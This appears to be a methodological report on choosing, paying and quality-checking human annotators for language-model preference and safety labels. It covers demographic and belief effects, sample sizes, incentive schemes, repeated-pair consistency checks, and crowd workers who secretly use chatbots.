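| Annotator characteristic | Association with rating the posts as racist | Share of variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.53 | 28% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.44 | 19% |
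| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.34 | 3% |
| Being Black rather than white | Not significant | – |

The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation shown in the last column. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.34 between groups of similar size corresponds to an r of about 0.17. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (d = 0.30).

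The correlations with beliefs are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. The questions on racist beliefs measured whether people deny racial inequality, and some of the posts expressed much the same idea ("Where is white history month?"), so the two measures overlap. Participants also answered these questions after rating the posts, and may have tried to be consistent with their ratings. Each correlation also uses a person's average over five posts, which is less noisy than a single label.

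Which beliefs are associated with ratings also depends on the material. For posts with swearing, traditional values had the strongest association (r = 0.25). For posts in African American English, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts.

A second study, closer to ordinary annotation, had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people per post, and cut each attitude scale to one question. Racist beliefs and views on the harm of hate speech were still significantly associated with ratings of the anti-Black posts. Politics, gender and race were not, though weak associations were harder to detect in the smaller pool. One well-chosen question about beliefs can therefore be informative, but such questions are sensitive, and annotators who fear losing work may not answer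 honestly.

### Comparing countries

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a large and demographically varied group to rate the safety of conversations between people and a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, includes 990 DICES conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. The 173 annotators came from the United States and India and were balanced by gender and country. They judged whether the chatbot's last response was unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure. Each question received an average of about 72 answers.

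Jafari and colleagues cite DICES as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement about safety. However, even 72 answers about a single conversation are too few to detect anything but a large difference between countries. If half come from each country and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the share answering "yes" has to differ by about 23 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Researchers have to combine many conversations to detect smaller differences.

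PRISM covers far more countries. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, held live conversations with language models and scored the responses. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite it as evidence that preferences about models are subjective and depend on context. Live conversations are closer to real use than a fixed set of prompts, but they make countries harder to compare. If Brazilians give lower scores than Germans, the Brazilians may be stricter or may have asked about subjects that the models handle badly. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some of the variation is also inconsistency within one person. DICES avoids the problem of differing topics because its annotators judged conversations from a fixed set.

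Country is also a crude category for grouping annotators. Some Malaysians may date their country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on a more divisive issue, in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. The privileges had the support of 73% of Malay respondents, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A developer who recruited Malaysian annotators without considering region or ethnicity could therefore get a majority for either view.

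Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians whether they found responses to 107 prompts acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, which three people judged. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority, which the researchers interpret as several valid cultural or practical viewpoints coexisting. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The figure shows that people often find more than one response acceptable, but it isn't evidence that culture is the reason. The sample is also too small to compare ethnic groups.

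Annotators can only choose between the responses they see, so preference data can miss cultural differences when those responses are too similar. If both responses to a question about caring for elderly parents assume that the parents will live alone, an annotator who expects them to live with their children has no way to record that. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Community Alignment project (2025) compared 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied much less among the models than among the people. The project also proposed ways of sampling more varied responses. Recruiting annotators in more countries will have little effect unless the responses also differ in ways that matter to people there.

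### Group differences and individual labels

A difference between groups can be real even if group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's label. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would label a certain response unsafe. In a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But someone who guessed each person's label from their gender would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. The gender difference that Sap and colleagues found was somewhat larger, but there was still only about a 60% chance that a randomly chosen woman would give the anti-Black posts a higher racism rating than a randomly chosen man would.

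Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States and compared three models:

1. The basic model had a separate component for each annotator.
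2. The demographic model also had components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation, with one trait tested at a time.
3. The control model had the same shared components, but the researchers assigned annotators to groups at random.

The real demographic groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or the random groups. For women's labels, macro F1 scores (out of 100) were 62.2 with the basic model, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. However, the models had already learned from other labels by the same annotators, so demographics may have had little to add.

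In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later tested demographics on people the model had not seen before. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on labels from 2,614 annotators for five tasks (intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety). The safety labels came from a smaller part of DICES. Along with each text, the model received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, both, or neither.

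Demographics slightly improved the model's predictions of how familiar annotators would label new texts. Each annotator's identification number helped much more, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. Demographics were almost no help in predicting how new annotators would label texts. The improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits, which the model could use to identify them individually.

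The experiment does not rule out weak demographic patterns that a model could learn only from more annotators. The safety task, for instance, had only 104 annotators. The model also received no information about annotators' politics or beliefs. Orlikowski and colleagues mention another study, of a small dataset, in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics. That finding agrees with Sap and colleagues' results and suggests that developers should measure relevant beliefs directly instead of inferring them from demographics.

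These findings are a reason not to use a language model to fill in labels for people missing from the pool based on their age, gender and race, or to treat one woman's label as the view of women in general. The composition of the pool still matters, because ordinary training depends on combined labels. In the earlier example, a large panel of women would probably label the response unsafe by majority vote and a large panel of men would probably label it safe, even though gender barely predicts individual labels.

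### Training models on ratings from different groups

There is less evidence that these differences carry over into trained models. Sap and colleagues examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the comparison can't show whether the annotators who labelled Perspective's training data caused it.

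Ali and colleagues tested the effect directly by training models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each response. All 1,761 prompts and responses concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. This gave participants a wide range of views to rate.

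The differences between groups are smaller than they first appear. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82). If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of men would. Similarly, if 40% of white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, the "44% higher" ratings from Black participants would mean that about 49% of them agreed. German and American participants did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, although comparing two Western countries is a weak test of cultural differences.

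For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups and used DPO to train a separate model on each set. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. They found three differences, all statistically significant:

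- Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants'.

The researchers also varied the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training method. For toxicity, most of these choices mattered more than the annotators' gender:

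| Choice | Additional reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Ratings from women instead of men | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 |
| All individual ratings instead of the majority rating | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses for scoring above the average of several responses to the same prompt. The comparison with DPO used models trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together.

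The annotator pool had a larger relative effect on emotional awareness than on toxicity. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083, and the gaps between groups, 0.046 and 0.049, were more than half that gain. The effect of annotator choice is therefore not always minor.

The advantage of keeping all the ratings may partly reflect how the researchers chose the majority rating. With about three ratings per response on a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and they broke ties at random. That could explain why training on the majority rating reduced toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than training on one rating picked at random (0.146). Averaging all the ratings into a single label reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242). Using only responses on which all annotators agreed reduced it by just 0.039, but also left fewer examples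 to train on.

The group results may depend on which people were sampled. They held across seven models, but all seven learned from the same people's ratings. The dataset includes only 138 Black participants, who gave about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and another 138 might have produced a different gap. Ali and colleagues could have checked this by splitting one group at random and training a model on each half. If the gap between those two models had been as large as the gaps between groups, the group differences would have meant little.

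The choice of judge is a more serious problem. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' emotional awareness, and the researchers checked its scores against two experts on only 50 responses. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants did, so they may have had a different idea of what emotional awareness is. A model trained on their ratings could match that idea well and still score poorly with GPT-4o-mini. The results show that the annotator pool measurably changed the models, but not that one group's ratings produced better models. Testing that would require people from each group to rate the trained models' responses.

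### Whom the annotators should represent

Early RLHF projects relied on small groups of people chosen mainly for their performance. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors about their backgrounds. Among those who replied, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American, and most were under 35. The group was varied but did not represent any particular population, including the model's users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank) cites an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were and how they trained them.

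Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, which starts by defining the population of interest. For most everyday requests, that population is naturally the people who will use the model, since they know whether an explanation is clear or a story is enjoyable. A developer can recruit annotators who match these users in language, country and what they use the model for. But current users may differ from the ones the developer hopes to attract, and they don't include people who left because they found the model useless.

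Users are a poor choice of annotators when a response mainly affects other people. A person who asks for jokes about an ethnic group may enjoy them, but the jokes also affect the people they are about. In such cases, the annotator pool should include the people affected. For posts in African American English, Sap and colleagues recommend including annotators who speak it, or who understand that its vocabulary isn't inherently toxic. Annotators therefore need to be knowledgeable as well as representative, and their race alone doesn't guarantee that knowledge.

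A developer who needs specialists still has to decide which ones to use. Jafari and colleagues note that in trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A pool of specialists may therefore need quotas for different professional approaches.

A project can use different pools of annotators for different judgements. For medical answers, doctors could check the facts while patients judge whether the explanation is understandable and considerate. The developer should settle in the guidelines, before annotation starts, what happens when patients prefer an answer that doctors consider wrong, because otherwise the larger pool will decide the outcome simply by supplying more labels.

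### Setting quotas

A quota fixes how many annotators to recruit from each group. Quotas should cover characteristics likely to affect how the material is labelled, which for contested topics include politics or relevant beliefs. Age, gender and ethnicity are easier to record, but a pool can match the population on all three and still be politically one-sided. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance, yet only 19% of their participants described themselves as conservative or rather conservative.

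To estimate the population's average preference, a developer should recruit annotators from each group in proportion to its share of the population. Finding out whether groups differ requires roughly equal numbers from each, which over-represents small groups. The developer can then weight the responses to restore the population's proportions.

Suppose a pool of annotators has 80 liberals and 20 conservatives, but the target population is evenly divided. Each liberal's label gets a weight of 0.625 (50% divided by 80%) and each conservative's a weight of 2.5 (50% divided by 20%). If 60% of the liberals and 40% of the conservatives prefer response A, weighting lowers its estimated support from 56% to 50%. The weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 64 people recruited in the right proportions. Weighting cannot help if a group is missing entirely, or if its few members in the pool are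 not typical of the group.

Different groups should label the same pairs so that their labels can be compared. In their second study, Sap and colleagues assigned every post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. In the toxicity dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023, annotators from different groups mostly labelled different comments, so they warn against comparing results between groups. A developer who assigns pairs by language or region will have the same problem.

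### How many annotators to recruit from each group

The number of annotators needed to detect a difference depends on how large it is. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of d = 0.30, like the one between Black and white participants' ratings of offensiveness, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 = 174.2, which rounds up to 175 people in each group. Halving the difference to 0.15 quadruples the number to about 700.

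Sap and colleagues had about 83 Black and 545 white participants in their first study. With groups of those sizes, they had only about a 72% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, so their failure to find a significant difference in ratings of racism is weak evidence that there was none. With 20 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.89 standard deviations or more, far larger than any of the gender or race differences here. InstructGPT's 40 annotators would make two groups of 20, and PRISM's 1,500 participants would give 20 per country if spread evenly over 75 countries.

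The sample size in the formula is the number of people, not the number of labels. Ten labels from one annotator all reflect the same person's habits, so collecting ten times as many labels from 20 people doesn't replace recruiting more people. Each person still needs to label several pairs, because the differences Sap and colleagues measured were between averages over five posts, and single labels are noisier. Studying combinations of characteristics requires more people. Comparing four ethnic groups takes 700 people at 175 each, and comparing liberals and conservatives within each group takes 1,400.

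A pilot with one or two comparisons chosen in advance is much cheaper. Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total, or roughly $5.50 each for a task that typically took ten minutes. At that rate, two groups of 175 would cost about $1,900. They also removed about a quarter of their initial recruits, who had failed attention or quality checks, so a developer who wants 350 usable participants would need to recruit about 470.

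## Pay, time pressure, fatigue and self-consistency

Even well-chosen annotators may rush, since checking claims takes time and payment per item doesn't compensate them for it. At the 60 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid, an annotator who takes three minutes earns £12 an hour, while one who takes nine minutes to look up the facts earns £4. Under an hourly rate, the developer pays for the extra time, but careless annotators earn as much as careful ones. A bonus for good work rewards care only if the developer can recognise good work, which is difficult when people may legitimately prefer different responses.

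### How pay changes effort

Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. A quota scheme, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better results for less money than paying for each piece.

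Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve quality. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and asked 1,000 workers on the same marketplace to find them. They offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers also received an unconditional $1, and others received the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Both bonus groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less because not everyone earned it.

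The researchers promised some workers the 50 cents for finding just one mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those who got this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers treat ordinary pay as partly conditional, because a client can reject poor work. This may explain why Mason and Watts got a different result, since a higher rate gives workers no reason to do more if they already know how much is enough.

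A bonus also has to be large enough to notice. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a 3-cent bonus on a 30-cent task made little difference, and another in which students did worse with a very small bonus than with none. In their own tests of four tasks, bonuses improved quality only where people who spent longer also did better. A developer can run a pilot to see whether annotators who take more time catch more of the errors in test pairs. If a choice depends mainly on taste, extra time may not improve the label.

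There is less evidence here on hourly pay. Ho and colleagues cite a study of a car-glass company whose workers performed better after it replaced hourly wages with pay per unit installed. But installed windscreens are easy to count. A labelling project that counts only finished labels will probably get more of them, whatever their quality.

None of these experiments involved preference labels, and some of their schemes would be harmful if used to collect such labels. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, another Mechanical Turk experiment, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their peers' answers. This is useful when there is a correct answer, but with preferences it pays annotators to guess the majority's choice and hide any view they expect to be unusual.

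### Time limits and fatigue

An hourly rate works much like pay per task if the vendor pays for only a fixed number of minutes on each pair. Suppose the rate is £15 an hour and the limit is ten minutes, so an annotator earns at most £2.50 per pair. An annotator who needs 15 minutes per pair earns £10 an hour. If the vendor shortens the limit to six minutes, the same annotator earns £6 an hour. Annotators who judge long conversations or technical answers lose the most, because these take longest to check.

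Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, mention exhaustion as a cause of bad preference labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators under time pressure may judge by superficial features. Neither group measured how much exhaustion or time pressure worsens the labels, so a developer cannot use their work to set a safe session length or time limit.

A developer can measure both effects in a pilot. To test time pressure, the developer can randomly assign annotators different time limits and compare how many known errors they catch. To test fatigue, the developer can shuffle the pairs so that difficult ones do not collect at the end, then compare each annotator's work in the first and last hours. This comparison should include only people who completed the session, since those who tire easily may leave early.

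### Paying for quality without a true label

Liu and colleagues ask how a developer can pay for careful work when no label is certain to be right. The finished model's performance is a weak measure of one annotator's care because it depends on many annotators' labels and other data. In their mathematical model, an annotator considers a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. The developer has to estimate η by checking a sample of labels.

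One way is to have an expert judge the same pairs. The probability that the annotator and the expert agree is

P(agreement with expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and q is the probability that the expert does. On close pairs, p and q are near ½, so c is near zero and even a careful annotator agrees with the expert only slightly more than half the time.

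The other way is to show annotators some pairs twice and measure their self-consistency, meaning how often they give the same answer. The model then gives

P(agreement with own earlier label) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ is the probability that a careful annotator's second answer is nevertheless random. Suppose p is 70%, q is 80% and δ is 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in their main simulations:

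| Annotator | Agreement with expert | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on every pair | 62% | 99% |
| Careful on 80% of pairs | 60% | 89% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% |

To tell the first two annotators apart with at most about a 10% risk of error either way, a developer would need about 35 repeated pairs or about 2,700 expert checks. Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, which make expert checks more informative, but Liu and colleagues calculate that on three public preference datasets an expert would still need to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator, assuming the expert knows exactly how preferences divide in the population.

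Repeats have an advantage only if δ is small. An annotator who agrees with their earlier labels 85% of the time may be careful on only 71% of pairs if δ is 0.02, or on every pair if δ is 0.3. A high δ is plausible when both responses are about equally good, because a careful person may choose differently on different days.

Annotators can also be consistent without being careful. Someone who always chooses the longer response will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated, and someone who copies a language model's answers may too. Expert checks and test pairs with known errors are therefore still necessary.

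The developer can base pay on the results in two ways. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the score. Suppose an annotator sees 50 repeated pairs and can earn a bonus of up to £50 on top of a base payment of £200. Under a binary contract with a threshold of 45 consistent answers, someone whose long-run consistency is 90% receives the full £50 about 62% of the time and no bonus otherwise. Under a linear contract that pays £1 per consistent answer, the same person nearly always receives a bonus between £41 and £49.

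Liu and colleagues show that the linear contract makes better use of a large sample. They measure how far the developer falls short of what it could achieve by observing η directly. With n repeats, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the best linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under the best binary one. Quadrupling the repeats therefore cuts the linear shortfall to a quarter, but the binary one only to slightly under half. The difference arises because annotators in the model dislike risk and have to be compensated when their pay depends on luck.

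These results come from proofs and simulations, not from paying real annotators. They also conflict somewhat with the evidence that small bonuses do little, because in the linear example, raising consistency from 90% to 100% adds only £5 to a payment of about £245. The developer would probably have to lower the base payment and pay more for each consistent answer.

### Evidence that annotators contradict themselves

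Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two datasets. The first was PRISM, in which participants placed each response on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In the second, described by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent:

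| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median share per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 36% | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages probably come from different sets of pairs. An appendix reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. The median of 56% fits this larger set much better than the set of 683.

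The larger set may consist mostly of different responses to the same prompt. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants scored up to four models' responses to each opening prompt. The paper's totals imply roughly 42,000 to 44,000 pairs of such responses, close to the number in the appendix. If the larger set is mostly these pairs, a gap of 15 points is usually just a preference for one response over another, and the 56% is a poor measure of self-contradiction. The 20% is more relevant, although fewer than half of those 136 cases involved identical responses.

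The PluriHarms figure is also too high. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two prompts equivalent in only three of those pairs. In the other four, one prompt is more harmful, so annotators should rate it higher. In about 106 of the 240 observations counted as "inconsistent", annotators did rate the more harmful prompt higher, by more than 15 points. The paper's detailed analysis counts these cases as consistent.

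On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of observations differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. But only one researcher judged the pairs equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at different levels of harm, and allowed up to two versions into the final dataset, so the two reactor prompts may have been written to differ. Annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average.

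### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers divided the cases into four types, each calling for different treatment:

| Type | Meaning | Recommended treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
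| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | Exclude the label or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the response or misunderstands the task | Fix the form or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be forming | Use the label for training | 1 |

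One person, for example, gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Someone also gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's message, and the researchers classify this case as a measurement artifact.

The types are useful for deciding what to do about a bad label, but the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is. The sample contains only 44 ratings, all of them inconsistent. The researchers also classified each case partly by the subject of the exchange. They report that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar content were non-attitudes, but they had already decided that such content gives people no basis for a preference.

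Some of the 44 may not be true repeats. The researchers matched the message, the response and the model, but not the earlier conversation, and "You're welcome" may deserve a different score after good advice than after bad advice. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and short responses could easily be identical. Some people may therefore have scored two copies side by side. Any difference between those scores would be odd, but it would not show a change of mind over time.

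### Consistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher than less consistent annotators did. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive rather than cancelling out across annotators.

However, they measured consistency here by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than with repeated items. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. By this measure, someone who rates every self-harm prompt around 90 is more consistent than someone who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one, though the second person may have read the prompts more carefully. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect whether people judge by topic or by detail.

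The claim that filtering changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts has a similar problem. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and compared the majority labels from different groups. Using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure apparently adds the two (28 prompts, or 18.7%), but removing the less consistent annotators changed only 17 labels, or 11%.

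Even 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels would change if the researchers removed a random half of the annotators. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where a slightly different panel can easily produce the opposite majority.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for their results, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content. On two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% on the reactor prompts. Random clicking would have affected both sets of prompts. But people may pay less attention to technical prompts, so inattention could still explain part of the difference.

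Ghafouri and colleagues object that richer noise models blur different types of response. They also argue, based on the 13-point gap, that standard noise models struggle with errors that lean in one direction.

The researchers also found that annotators' background, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in measured consistency. Developers who want consistent annotators will therefore probably have to test them during the work.

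### How to plant repeated pairs

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators produce 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, so 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The following procedure builds on their advice:

1. Choose repeats at random from each type of prompt, and add some pairs with an obvious winner. Leave out greetings and other exchanges that give people no basis for a preference.
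2. Decide what the repeats have to detect. Twenty are enough to identify guessing, since a person who guesses will match at least 15 earlier answers only about 2% of the time. Distinguishing 80% consistency from 90% takes about 80 repeats.
3. Show each pair again in a later session if possible, and always after at least 20 other pairs. Do not identify the repeats. If pay depends on them, remember that annotators have a reason to look for them and keep notes.
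4. Swap the two responses in half of the repeats and score that half separately. Someone who always chooses the first response will be 100% consistent when the order stays the same and 0% consistent when it changes.
5. To study fatigue, show some pairs early in both sessions and others late in both sessions.
6. Count a change of winner separately from a change of strength. Moving from "slightly better" to "much better" for the same response matters less than choosing the other one.
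7. Keep both labels in the records, but use only the first for training, so that repeated pairs do not count twice.

The developer should then examine the results by pair as well as by annotator:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator often changes their answer, even on obvious pairs | Guessing or carelessness | Review their other labels before excluding them |
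| Many annotators change their answers on the same pair | Weak preferences or an unclear task | Clarify the guidelines, allow ties or drop the pair |
| Answers change mainly when the responses swap places | A habit of favouring one position | Retrain the annotator and check earlier labels |
| Answers change more often late in sessions | Fatigue | Shorten sessions and test again |
| Annotators are consistent but disagree with each other | Different preferences or interpretations of the guidelines | Ask for reasons, since repeats cannot separate the two |

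## Annotators who use language models to produce their labels

Repeated pairs expose annotators who guess, but they may miss annotators who copy a language model's choices. Annotators who are paid per task have a financial reason to copy, and the developer then pays for human judgement but gets a model's. Nobody knows how often this happens with preference labels. The available studies mostly cover people who use models to write answers for surveys and similar online tasks.

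### First estimates, from 2023

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had 44 workers on Mechanical Turk write 46 summaries of medical abstracts around 1 June 2023. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from those people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It marked 46% of the new summaries as model-written at a 50% probability threshold and 33% at a 98% threshold. It also marked as human all five summaries that keystroke records showed were typed without pasting, which gives the results some support. But the sample was tiny, and the confidence intervals of the two estimates together span 20% to 61%. Summarising is also hard for a person and easy for a model, so workers had an unusually strong temptation to use one.

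A follow-up used the same task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, in July 2023. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, first estimated that about a third of workers used a model. They then randomly assigned another 720 people to nine combinations of countermeasures, including these four:

| Countermeasure | Use estimated by classifier | Use admitted by workers |
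|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Copy and paste disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Both | 15.8% | 9.1% |

With about 80 people per condition, the small effect of either measure alone could be due to chance. Across all nine conditions, however, both measures significantly reduced language model use, whereas asking people to summarise "in your own words" did not.

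The direct request not to use language models reduced admissions much more than estimated use, probably because people who ignored it did not want to say so. A developer who forbids models therefore can't rely on annotators to report using them. Disabling copy and paste also makes model use harder to detect, because it removes one of the best signs of it. People who received the direct request left more essential keywords out of their summaries.

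### Rates since 2025

More recent studies of Prolific have found lower rates. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers examined keystrokes from three studies with 928 participants, run between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% of participants submitted answers they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. This group scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a developer who keeps the best performers could end up selecting for model use.

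Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared Prolific and Mechanical Turk. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using a model. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The exact rates are uncertain, but the samples are large enough to establish a gap that wide. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

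Their countermeasures had mixed results. On Prolific, apparent AI use fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked not to use it, but the 8% was only four people and the difference was not significant. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a model after the researchers disabled copy and paste, down from 83.7%. That fall is hard to interpret because the researchers could no longer use pasting to detect model use. Poor answers became a problem instead, with 29.4% of participants giving replies such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

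Estimates of language model use depend heavily on the detection method. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used language models to detect AI-written answers in four surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of the earlier answers and 31% of the later ones, while GPT-4 flagged 42% and 54%. The flags on the earlier answers are almost certainly false alarms, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021.

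Researchers' impressions are not a reliable guide either. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed model use, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the rest.

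### Automated agents

An AI agent can complete a whole survey without a person reading it. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, they report detecting agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses, however, looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models.

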